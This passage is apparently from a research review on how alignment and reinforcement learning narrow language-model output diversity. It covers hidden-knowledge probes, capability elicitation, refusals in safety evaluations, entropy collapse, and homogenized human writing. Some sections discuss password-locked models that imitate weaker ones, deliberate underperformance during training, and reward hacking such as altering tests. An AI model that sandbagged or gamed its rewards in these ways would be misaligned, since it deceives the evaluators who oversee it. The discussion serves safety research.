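External scores use only the model's output probabilities. The researchers tried the probability that the model writes the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked to check it. The internal score comes from a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's intermediate computations as it processes a question and an answer. The researchers trained the probe on other questions, mostly ones the model had answered correctly. A model has hidden knowledge if the probe ranks answers better than every external score.

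One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Google's Gemma 2 9B gave the answer "BMW" a probability of 76 percent and "Volvo" about 1 percent. The two right and four wrong candidate answers formed eight pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer. Ranking answers by the model's probability of writing them put the right answer first in three pairs, and asking the model to check the answers did so in five. The probe did so in all eight, even though Gemma never wrote the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 samples.

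The full study used about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. Gekhman and colleagues added the reference answer by hand if the model had not produced it. Across three models, internal knowledge exceeded the best external score by a relative 40 percent on average. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama 3 8B.

For 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9 percent of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one although the model had never produced it, which limits what sampling can achieve. Greedy decoding answered 21.2 percent of the questions correctly, and choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised this to 23.7 percent. The figure would have been 32 percent if the reference answer had always been among the candidates.

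As with rare harmful answers, a thousand failures do not prove that the model cannot produce an answer. Ranking the right answer first is also easier than recalling it. A random ranking would put the right answer above five wrong ones one time in six, but above a hundred wrong ones only about one time in a hundred, so the evidence is stronger when the model has produced more different wrong answers.

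The probe can only rank answers that someone has already supplied, so it does not help an attacker who lacks the answer. The danger is therefore smaller than the phrase "hidden knowledge" suggests, but the finding matters for safety if another method, such as fine-tuning, can make the model write the answer.

The study also does not show that alignment hid anything. Gekhman and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned versions of the three models, because those are the ones people use, so the same gap might have existed before post-training.

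#### Reasoning and hints

Much stronger models have a similar gap. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of which reversed the fact by asking for its subject.

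GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but could not recall 25 to 33 percent without reasoning. Reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly. The standard for knowing a fact is strict, since a model that fails one question out of four does not meet it. Even so, an evaluator who turns reasoning off to save money could seriously underestimate a model.

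A very small hint can have a similar effect. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) wrote the first token of the right answer into the replies of 16 instruction-tuned models and let the models continue. On English questions with answers of at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. Random first tokens lowered accuracy.

Supplying the correct first token gives away part of the answer. Anyone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with P can guess Paris. The experiment therefore compared correct first tokens with wrong ones that fit the same type of answer and were about equally probable. The four models in this test continued the correct token more confidently on 60 to 67 percent of questions, compared with 50 percent expected by chance, which is real but modest evidence that they recognized it.

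Evaluators can often elicit seemingly inaccessible answers without the hint if they combine step-by-step reasoning with repeated sampling. When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned step by step and had 16 attempts, it corrected 77 percent of the errors that the hint had corrected, and the 70-billion-parameter version corrected 62 percent. Sixteen attempts without reasoning did much worse.

#### Before and after fine-tuning

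In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the before-and-after comparison that these studies lack, but they trained the model on medical exam questions instead of alignment data. After fine-tuning, the Llama 3.1 8B base model's score on TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, fell from 65 to 44 percent, while its multiple-choice scores on other subjects hardly changed. On a matched set of facts, the model could still select many answers that it no longer wrote.

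Most of the apparent loss came from the scoring. The researchers examined 300 questions that the base model had answered correctly and the fine-tuned model had failed. In 77 percent of these cases, the fine-tuned model's answer was too wordy or in the wrong format for a test that required an exact match. When the prompt included four worked examples, the fine-tuned model answered 90 percent of the 300 correctly. Post-training can thus make a model seem to lack knowledge it still has.

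Comparisons of models' internal workings also suggest that post-training leaves most knowledge in place. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) found that base and post-trained models store facts in the same locations and represent truthfulness in very similar ways, but represent refusal differently. This fits the view that alignment mostly changes whether a model answers, although a fact can stay in the same place and still become harder to retrieve.

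### How much fine-tuning it takes to recover a skill

If a model has a skill that prompting does not bring out, evaluators can train the model to use it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues tested this method in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise, then tried to recover the skill without the password.

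On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a model learns less from one letter than from a whole solution. Training on one subject also tended to restore performance on others, even when the researchers had locked each with a different password.

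Poor demonstrations recovered less, no matter how many the researchers used. They point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous knowledge by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model, which weakened the conclusions that could be drawn from the test. The problem grows as models overtake the people who might write better demonstrations. On one of the tests in OpenAI's card, virology experts averaged 22 percent and Astra scored 56 percent.

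Evaluators who have no expert demonstrations can use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. In the experiment, this recovered most of the programming skill. It worked poorly in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that it rarely produced a correct solution to reward. A model with severely narrowed outputs could cause the same problem, so this elicitation method is the most vulnerable to reduced diversity.

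Greenblatt and colleagues warn that naturally hidden skills may be harder to recover. They had usually trained the models to be good at the task before locking them, which may have made the skill easier to recover. In a small artificial task, models trained from the start to hide the skill needed two to four times as many demonstrations to recover it. The results are encouraging for skills that fine-tuning has recently hidden, the case that most resembles narrowing.

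*Exploration Hacking* (2026) examines a further risk, that a model could deliberately underperform during the very training meant to bring out its abilities.

### What developers and institutes do

Developers have two main ways to keep refusals from distorting a test. They can test a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained without the usual refusals, or adjust the ordinary version's score. OpenAI did both for Astra. Its adjustment counts every refusal as a success, which gives a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do. The table shows the results on four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, with the thresholds OpenAI uses as a guide.

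| Test | Threshold | Score | Refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The adjustment moved Astra's score on the hands-on knowledge test from below the threshold to above it. The test has 60 questions, so the scores correspond to 38 right answers and 16 refusals or deliberately incomplete replies. Counting all 16 as successes may be too generous, but leaving them out still puts Astra above the threshold, with 38 of 44 questions correct, or 86 percent. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, excludes refusals this way.

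Refusals can therefore make a model look less capable than it is, by enough to change a safety decision, but evaluators who know about the refusals can correct for them. The correction also matters when comparing models over time. Astra refused more often than its predecessors on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributed large changes in the reported scores mostly to safety training.

OpenAI also used a helpful-only version in its tests of more advanced biological design. The difference was small, so refusals evidently had little effect on the scores for these tasks. The helpful-only model did slightly better at predicting which cells a virus could enter (0.45 against 0.42) and slightly worse at predicting how mutations affect a protein (0.35 against 0.40). Both versions stayed below the thresholds.

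Anthropic also tested whether a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign on its own. This version fell well short of the ability needed. The fully trained model refused, so testing it alone could not have shown whether it was unable or unwilling to run the campaign. Anthropic later ran the same kind of test on a helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1.

Unlike base models, helpful-only models have been trained to follow instructions, and the stages of training that teach this can remove much of the variety in a model's outputs. Testing a helpful-only model deals with refusals, but an answer may be just as unlikely to appear as it is in the safety-trained model.

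Repeated attempts address that problem more directly, and OpenAI used them in its hacking tests. On ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known browser flaws into working attacks, a model gets credit for anything it achieves in any of five attempts. OpenAI's experts also gave Astra far more time and computing power than a standard test allows. Working with up to 64 copies of itself, Astra broke into a browser build after 29 hours and adapted the attack to the official release in another 12. A short test might have missed an ability like this even in a model with very varied answers.

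Nevertheless, OpenAI calls its results "a lower bound on potential capabilities". It acknowledges that more prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or different supporting software could bring out behaviour that neither it nor its outside testers observed. Tests can also overstate capabilities. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then exploited a different historical one from memory. OpenAI thinks such recall may have inflated the score.

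#### How far the tests can rule out a skill

Greenblatt and colleagues noted in 2024 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all planned to use fine-tuning in their evaluations. But planning to use a method does not settle how much effort is enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's policy half marks on this point. The policy listed prompting, fine-tuning and tool use, and included a commitment to overcome refusals, but it did not explain why these efforts would match a real attacker's.

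The amount of effort put into elicitation can greatly affect evaluation results. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the evaluation group METR found in 2024 that differences in elicitation changed results on certain agentic tasks much more than differences between model versions did. The paper also describes the UK AI Security Institute's view that any single result is a snapshot that means little without information about how evaluators obtained it.

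Outside testers may also have too little time. The institute tested Astra on a different question, whether people could monitor the model's reasoning. It could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent, and it told OpenAI's readers that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests are generally "not yet sufficient to rule out" a given harmful capability. It calls for efficient ways to detect rare or suppressed abilities that are hard to bring out in the laboratory. This conclusion supports the critics' general worry about false assurance. However, the paper does not single out reduced output diversity as the cause, and evidence from practice points more often to refusals, short tests and weak elicitation.

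### Tests that models write

Reduced output diversity can also weaken a test when a model writes the test prompts. Developers use models for this because people cannot write enough prompts, and a model whose outputs cluster around a few ideas will write many versions of the same attack.

Suppose there are 100 kinds of attack. A varied author that chooses evenly among them will cover about 87 kinds in 200 prompts. A narrow author that devotes 90 percent of its prompts to five kinds, and spreads the rest evenly over the others, will cover about 23. The narrow author would need roughly 2,000 prompts to cover as many kinds as the varied one. If a developer reported only the number of prompts, the two 200-prompt tests would look equally thorough.

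An aligned model may also refuse part of a writing task. Grok-3, for example, refused to paraphrase a few of the harmful requests that Angell and colleagues gave it.

The problem is worse if the same author supplies both the training prompts and the test, because the model may learn to resist little beyond the kinds of prompts that author tends to write. OpenAI used attacker models to write the prompts for its fixed tests of whether Astra could resist attempts to get around its refusals. As a precaution, it took half of those prompts from an attacker that had supplied no training data. Astra refused at high rates. In longer conversations, OpenAI used attackers quite different from those in training and counted a defence as successful only if Astra avoided giving unsafe help in all n attempts.

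Using a separate attacker is much better than testing a model on prompts from whoever wrote its training data, but two attackers can miss the same kinds of attack, especially if their developers trained them in similar ways. Evaluators could check for this by counting the distinct kinds of attack in a test and comparing them with those that human testers devise.

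## Training runs that measure exploration

An evaluator who suspects that a model has a hidden skill can draw more samples, or write out the right answer and see whether the model recognizes it. But reinforcement learning usually relies only on answers the model produces during training. If reduced diversity makes an answer very rare, the model may never produce it during training, and developers then can't reward it if it is good or penalize it if it is bad.

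### How training learns from a group of answers

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for RLVR. It compares each answer's score with the scores of the whole group of answers that the model sampled for the same problem:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose one of 16 answers is right and scores 1, while the other 15 score 0. The right answer has an advantage of about 3.9 and each wrong answer about −0.26. If all 16 answers are wrong or all 16 are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

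A good behaviour with a probability of 1 percent appears in 1 − 0.99^16, or about 15 percent, of groups of 16 attempts. At a probability of 0.01 percent, it appears in about 0.16 percent of groups. If the model attempts a problem in 20 such groups over a training run, the behaviour has a 96 percent chance of appearing at least once at the higher probability and a 3 percent chance at the lower. The difference between 1 percent and 0.01 percent therefore largely determines whether training can reinforce the behaviour, though an ordinary user would hardly notice it.

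### Why narrowing feeds on itself

An update can narrow or broaden a model's output, depending on which answer it rewards. Suppose a model uses method A 70 percent of the time and method B 30 percent, for an entropy of 0.88 bits. Entropy falls to 0.72 bits if A is right and training raises its share to 80 percent, but rises to 0.97 bits if B is right and training raises its share to 40 percent. A base model's more likely answers are usually also better, so updates that lower entropy are more common. As entropy falls, rare answers appear in fewer groups, so training has fewer chances to reward them and raise entropy again.

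Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derive a formula for this loop. For a small update with learning rate η,

change in entropy ≈ −η · Cov(log π(a), π(a) · A(a))

where π(a) is the probability of an answer a and A(a) is its advantage. The covariance is positive when likely answers tend to score well, and entropy then falls. The derivation treats each answer's probability as separately adjustable, which is not true of a neural network, so the researchers checked it during a training run of Qwen2.5-7B. The covariance and the fall in entropy followed very similar curves. Both were large early in training, and the covariance stayed positive throughout. It was higher on easy problems than on hard ones, so the problems with least left to teach the model did the most to narrow it.

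*Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) found the same imbalance by adding up the changes in entropy token by token. Under GRPO, updates that lowered entropy consistently outweighed those that raised it, until entropy levelled off.

### Does lost entropy limit performance?

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming without a KL penalty. In every run, entropy dropped sharply and then drifted toward zero, while test scores rose quickly and levelled off. On average, 73 percent of the drop in entropy and 76 percent of the improvement in test scores came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps.

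A simple curve fitted the results:

R = b − a · exp(H)

Here R is the test score, H is the average entropy per token measured with natural logarithms, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and the training data. Exp(H) is the effective number of next tokens, so in this formula the score rises linearly as that number falls toward one. With a = 10 and b = 60, for example, a model with two effective tokens would score 40, and a model with one would score 50, the maximum, because entropy cannot fall below zero. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted scores over the next 200 steps with an average error of about one percentage point.

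Cui and colleagues conclude that models trade entropy for reward and stop improving when entropy runs out. The curve alone does not establish this, because a model that has learned the right answers will concentrate on them. Falling entropy may therefore be a result of learning, and the plateau may mean only that the model has little left to learn from the training problems. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that other researchers trained a model to minimize entropy and its performance improved. Cui and colleagues also caution that the relation may not be universal, because experiments with other models and training data have produced different patterns.

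Their intervention is better evidence. They restricted updates on the tokens with the highest covariance, which do most to lower entropy. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), part of the documentation for an open training library, one version of this method kept entropy more than ten times as high as ordinary GRPO did after GRPO's entropy levelled off. The average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 38.6 to 40.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8 to 52.2 for a 32-billion-parameter one. Restricting updates also changes which tokens the model learns from, so the extra entropy may not explain the whole gain. Simply adding a reward for entropy did not work.

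Average token entropy is also an imperfect measure of exploration. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found that high entropy coincided with rare solutions and with words that connect steps of reasoning, such as "because" and "however". But a model can vary its wording more while trying fewer strategies. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) gives an example in which token entropy rises from 6.85 to 7.27 while the entropy of the model's strategies falls from 2.77 to 2.14, equivalent to a drop from about 16 strategies to 8.5.

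### Base models that overtake their trained versions

Pass@k at large k tests more directly whether training has left a model unable to find some solutions. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The models tested on mathematics included Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

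The trained models did better than the base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every test when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate run, the share of training problems that the model solved at the first attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts steadily fell.

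Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' successes on later attempts, because the tests usually checked only the final answer. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the base model solved 25 of these and reasoned correctly at least once on 24. The trained model also solved 25 and reasoned correctly at least once on 23. The programming results point the same way, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

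They also raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. This narrowed the gap only slightly, which suggests that training had changed which solutions the model could reach as well as how evenly it chose among them. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 left first-attempt accuracy about the same but made pass@128 much worse. This fits the mathematical argument that a weak penalty does not protect variety.

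Yue and colleagues infer that RLVR makes a model faster at finding solutions it could already produce but adds no new ones. The base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. The evidence that the trained model's lines of reasoning already exist in the base model is weaker, because that analysis used only two competition problems.

#### Which problems training loses

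Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, traces the losses to "boundary problems," which the base model solves between about 0.2 and 10 percent of the time. The lower limit corresponds to a 40 percent chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. Zhou used groups of eight answers, so at a success rate of 1 percent, 92 percent of groups contain no right answer and give the model nothing to learn from. Updates from easier problems change the same weights and may make the rare solution even rarer.

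Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics three times with ordinary GRPO and three times with an added safeguard. If the base model failed a problem in all eight trial attempts, the safeguard replaced the usual training on that problem with a penalty for moving away from the base model. The table shows the average share of test problems solved.

| Attempts allowed | Base model | GRPO | GRPO with safeguard |
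|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2% | 25.1% | 29.0% |
| 16 | 39.2% | 49.6% | 58.0% |
| 64 | 57.8% | 60.8% | 67.9% |
| 256 | 69.1% | 68.3% | 73.0% |

Ordinary GRPO seems to have lowered average pass@256 by less than one percentage point, but performance on some problems changed much more. In a separate study of 3,000 problems, models trained with GRPO failed an average of 654 boundary problems that the base model had solved, compared with 91 when Zhou used the safeguard. Pass@256 on boundary problems fell by 39 points with GRPO and rose by about 2 with the safeguard. An appendix counts only 201 such failures across all categories, so it must cover a different set of problems, probably those in the smaller test.

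The safeguard protected rare solutions and improved results both on the first attempt and within 256 attempts, which supports Zhou's explanation. On MATH500, an easier test, the base model already solved 96.2 percent of problems within 256 attempts, and ordinary GRPO raised this to 97.2 percent. Whether pass@k falls therefore depends heavily on how many boundary problems a test contains.

### Does lower pass@k mean less varied reasoning?

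Critics object that pass@k is a poor measure of reasoning. *BODHI* (Saha, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two of their arguments. Wen and colleagues had a language model grade the reasoning as well as the final answer, and found that RLVR made the reasoning more valid than the base model's, although the results at large k were mixed. Yuan and colleagues deny that a fall in pass@k shows a loss of varied reasoning, and compare the fall to overtraining.

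Zhou's results give the overtraining view some support. In a single comparison run, a model trained for only 300 steps matched the final first-attempt accuracy of ordinary GRPO and solved 70.2 percent of problems within 256 attempts, compared with 68.4 percent for the model trained for all 1,000 steps. A developer could therefore have avoided some of the loss on repeated attempts by stopping early, without lowering first-attempt accuracy.

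To measure variety directly, Saha and colleagues collected about 20,000 solutions to 235 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They used a language model to group steps that had the same meaning, so a reworded step did not count as a new one. They then compared distilled models, which are trained on another model's solutions, before and after further training by RLVR, sampling 128 continuations from each of 200 partly finished solutions. After RLVR, Qwen3-8B produced on average about 2 fewer next steps with distinct meanings, and Google's Gemma 3 12B about 8 fewer.

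Mazes provided a cleaner test because every legal move is known. The table gives the share of 500 mazes that Qwen3-8B solved.

| Restriction during the test | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 13.0% |
| Moves into walls blocked | 62.6% | 39.2% |
| Shortest path blocked | 3.8% | 4.6% |

Without restrictions, RLVR nearly doubled the success rate, seemingly in large part by teaching the model not to walk into walls. When software blocked moves into walls, the earlier model solved many more mazes because it tried a wider range of legal paths. Blocking the shortest path cut the later model's success rate by about 65 percent and the earlier model's by about 50 percent, which suggests that RLVR made the model more dependent on one route.

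The narrower models were also better at recovering from mistakes. Qwen3-8B's probability of turning back at a dead end rose from 0.7 to 15.4 percent. Models trained with RLVR were more likely to reach the right answer after the researchers inserted an irrelevant step into a mathematical solution. A model can therefore consider fewer alternatives at each point and still be better at abandoning a bad one. These comparisons show what RLVR changed after distillation, but they do not show how either model compares with its base model.

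### Is the loss inevitable?

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training could surpass the base model. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProRL* that it can, and that prolonged training uncovers strategies that base models do not reach even with extensive sampling. This contradicts the strong claim that RLVR only selects among existing solutions. However, no finite test can show that a base model is unable to produce something. For example, 256 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of about 1 percent. Still, if the base model almost never used a strategy and training makes it common, training has added a practical ability, and an evaluator should not treat the base model's score as an upper limit.

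Running the same training for longer may fail. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), one extended run's score on a programming test dropped sharply, and in other cases progress stopped while the KL divergence from the reference model suddenly rose. The researchers recovered by making the current model the new reference and resetting the optimizer, the part of the training program that tracks past updates. After a reset, the KL penalty no longer pulls the model toward the original reference model.

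Rounding errors may have caused some reported collapses. GRPO often uses one batch of answers for several updates, and it limits how far a token's probability can move, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin et al., 2026) shows that rounding can distort this limit. Training software commonly rounds the logarithms of probabilities to a 16-bit format called BF16. Errors of +0.1 and −0.1 in a logarithm average to zero, but they multiply the probability ratio by 1.105 and 0.905, which average 1.005, so the calculated ratio is too high on average. Tokens that are becoming more likely therefore reach the upper limit too soon, and tokens that are becoming less likely can fall too far. This makes it harder for training to promote rare correct answers, and entropy falls faster.

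The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to use software tools with the algorithm from *DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO that lets probabilities rise further than they can fall. Entropy had collapsed in this setting, but it increased rapidly once they corrected the rounding and switched to a more precise 16-bit format. Results from a single training method can therefore reflect the software as much as reinforcement learning. Zhou's runs also used BF16, so rounding may have worsened the losses he measured. It cannot easily explain the safeguard's advantage, because both sets of runs used the same format.

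Rounding accounts for only part of the narrowing. The analyses by Petrenko and colleagues and by Cui and colleagues both imply that entropy will fall whenever likely answers already score better than unlikely ones, even with perfect arithmetic. How much it falls depends on the algorithm. In Petrenko and colleagues' experiments, training with GRPO removed nearly 90 percent of the entropy, while a method that used each batch only once removed considerably less. Olmo 3 also improved greatly in the programming run described earlier without an overall loss of diversity, which is further evidence that developers can avoid much of the narrowing.

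### What unsampled behaviour means for safety

Developers also use reinforcement learning to correct harmful behaviour, and the same sampling limits apply. Zhou's runs drew about 2 million answers each. In a safety training run of that size, a harmful behaviour with a probability of one in 10,000 would appear about 200 times, and training could penalize it each time it appeared beside harmless answers. A behaviour with a probability of one in 100 million would have a 2 percent chance of appearing during training, but a service that gave a billion answers a day would produce it about ten times daily.

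Narrowing can therefore keep later training from correcting a harmful behaviour. If earlier training reduces the behaviour's probability from one in 10,000 to one in 100 million, ordinary users are much safer, but later training will probably never penalize it directly. Someone who finds the right prompt may then still be able to bring it out. Training on other answers could still weaken or strengthen it indirectly. *Exploration Hacking* examines the risk that a model could cause this problem deliberately.

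Very common failures can also go uncorrected. If all 16 answers to a request are equally harmful, they receive the same score and the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. Testers can find such failures easily, but the model cannot learn a better response from its own samples if it never produces one. Developers can avoid this by supplying the better answer through supervised fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues recovered hidden skills from very few demonstrations, which suggests that this may not require much data. The danger is greatest when developers do not know what the better answer should be or that the failure exists.

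The most relevant experiment tested whether a collapsed model could still learn something new. Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics and then on AppWorld, a set of tasks that require a model to operate software, and repeated the experiment with the stages reversed. In both orders, models trained first with GRPO did significantly worse in the second stage than models whose first stage had preserved entropy. If safety training works the same way, it will be less effective after a stage that destroys entropy. But both tasks tested ability, and learning to refuse a request may need much less exploration than learning to operate unfamiliar software.

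Entropy collapse may also make a model harder to supervise. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) links more severe collapse to worse calibration, a poorer match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A person who checks only the answers a model seems unsure about would miss more of its errors.

#### Exploration and reward hacking

On the other hand, a model that explores less may discover fewer ways to cheat. Reward hacking occurs when a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted, for example by altering a test instead of repairing the program. A cheat with a probability of 0.01 percent would appear in about one in 625 groups of 16. If narrowing made it a hundred times rarer, it would appear in about one in 62,500 groups, and a short training run might never reward it.

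This protection depends on when the narrowing happens. Once training has rewarded a cheat that works every time, further narrowing will concentrate probability on it. If developers then repair the scoring program but all 16 answers still use the old cheat, every answer scores zero and training has no honest attempt to reward. Low entropy can therefore delay the discovery of a cheat but also make the cheat harder to remove.

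The evidence is thin and largely anecdotal. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), researchers wanted a model to write down its observations before answering spatial questions. A few extreme samples left the observations blank but kept the required format. When the researchers added a reward for length, some answers earned it by repeating empty formatting tags. Variation among the samples let the training algorithm find the loophole and let the researchers notice it. The episode does not show whether a model with less varied output would have cheated less.

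Developers have more direct ways to discourage cheating than limiting exploration. *DAPO* uses a verifiable reward instead of a learned reward model, because models often exploit learned ones. But a score calculated by a program can also diverge from what developers want. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

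## Experiments with people who write and think with AI

A model's samples are used in later training, and people who write with the model also learn from them. Several experiments have tested whether this makes these people's work more alike.

### Writing with a base model and an aligned model

Padmakumar and He came closest to isolating the effect of alignment in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023). They hired 38 experienced writers on the freelancing site Upwork and collected 300 short essays on ten topics, such as the most important things students learn at school. The writers produced a third of the essays alone, a third with the base model davinci and a third with the RLHF-trained text-davinci-003. When a writer pressed Tab, the model offered five continuations, which the writer could accept, edit or ignore.

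Writers relied on the two models about equally. They accepted about 70 percent of each model's suggestions, and the text they accepted made up 36 percent of the characters in essays written with the base model and 32 percent in those written with the aligned model. Heavier use of one model is therefore unlikely to explain any difference between the essays.

To compare content, the researchers had another model reduce each essay to about seven key points.

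| | Alone | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average overlap with other essays on the topic (0 to 1) | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Key points that were distinct | 79% | 78% | 74% |
| Five-word phrases that were distinct | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

The share of distinct key points depends on how similar two points must be to count as one, but the three groups kept the same order at every similarity threshold tried. Essays written with the aligned model overlapped significantly more than those in either other group, while essays written with the base model did not differ significantly from those people wrote alone. The aligned model's effect is small, with about 8 percent more overlap than in essays people wrote alone.

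Padmakumar and He used keystroke records to trace the extra similarity to the model's text. The aligned model's five suggestions overlapped with one another nearly twice as much as the base model's (0.20 versus 0.11). The phrases writers typed themselves were about equally varied in all three groups.

OpenAI built text-davinci-003 on a later base model than davinci, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of alignment. Each person also wrote about eight essays, so the 300 essays are not fully independent. Both models are now very old, but few later experiments include a base model.

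### Better stories that resemble one another

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for young readers. One group worked alone, a second could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered help.

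Stories by writers with access to five AI-generated ideas scored 8.1 percent higher for novelty and 9.0 percent higher for usefulness, defined as suitability for the audience and for publication. The ideas mostly helped writers who had scored low on an earlier creativity test and made little difference for the most creative writers.

The stories also became more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the rest of its group rose by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 with five. The scores of people working alone spanned 8.1 points, so these increases amount to 11 and 9 percent of that range. Stories in both AI groups were about 5 percent more similar to GPT-4's ideas, which suggests that writers anchored on what they had read.

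Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains by using the model but readers as a whole get a narrower range of stories. Their experiment measured the effect of using GPT-4, but it had no base-model group, so it cannot show how much of that effect came from post-training.

### How large the effect is across studies

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 estimates from 19 studies that compared people using generative AI with people working alone. A conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports that the AI users' output was more similar, by an average of about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.334). If similarity scores followed bell curves of equal width, a random score from the AI group would exceed one from the other group 59 percent of the time, compared with 50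 percent if AI had no effect. Publication bias did not explain the result.

An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), estimated a much larger loss of diversity of 0.86 standard deviations, which corresponds to 73 percent instead of 59. The gap between the two averages is a reason not to assume that either applies to every use of AI.

The type of task accounts for some of the variation. De Rooij and Biskjaer found more convergence when people had to solve a defined problem than when they answered very open prompts. A news report on the analysis, *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026), gives improving public transportation as an example of the first and listing creative uses for a paperclip as an example of the second. A defined problem has fewer sensible answers, so users may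 rely more on the model's most typical ones.

### When AI makes a group more varied

Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, found the opposite effect. They asked 844 volunteers to invent uses for everyday objects, such as a tire or a shoe, after reading example ideas. Some saw only ideas from earlier participants, and others saw a mixture with few or many ideas from GPT-3.5. Each new idea became an example for later participants in the same condition, so the researchers could watch each chain develop over 20 turns.

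Groups that saw many AI ideas produced a more diverse set of ideas, though the individual ideas were no more creative. In the chains without AI, ideas grew more alike over time as people imitated one another. Seeing many AI ideas seems to have interrupted that convergence.

Two features of the design probably explain the contrast with Doshi and Hauser. Participants read AI ideas alongside other ideas but had no model to write with. The comparison group was also reading other people's ideas, so its members were already influencing one another. The experiment suggests that AI can counteract groupthink, which is compatible with AI making independent writers' work more alike.

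#### How adoption changes diversity

Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, give a formula that accounts for both outcomes. Suppose a share x of people use the model. Let H be the average difference between two pieces of work by people working alone, A the average difference between two AI-assisted pieces, and M the average difference between one of each. The diversity of everything the population produces is

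D = (1 − x)²H + x²A + 2x(1 − x)M

The three terms cover the possible pairs of randomly chosen people, who may both work alone (H), both use the model (A), or differ in whether they use it (M). With H = 0.60, A = 0.40 and M = 0.70, assisted work is much less varied than unassisted work but also quite unlike it.

| Share using the model | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity | 0.60 | 0.625 | 0.60 | 0.525 | 0.40 |

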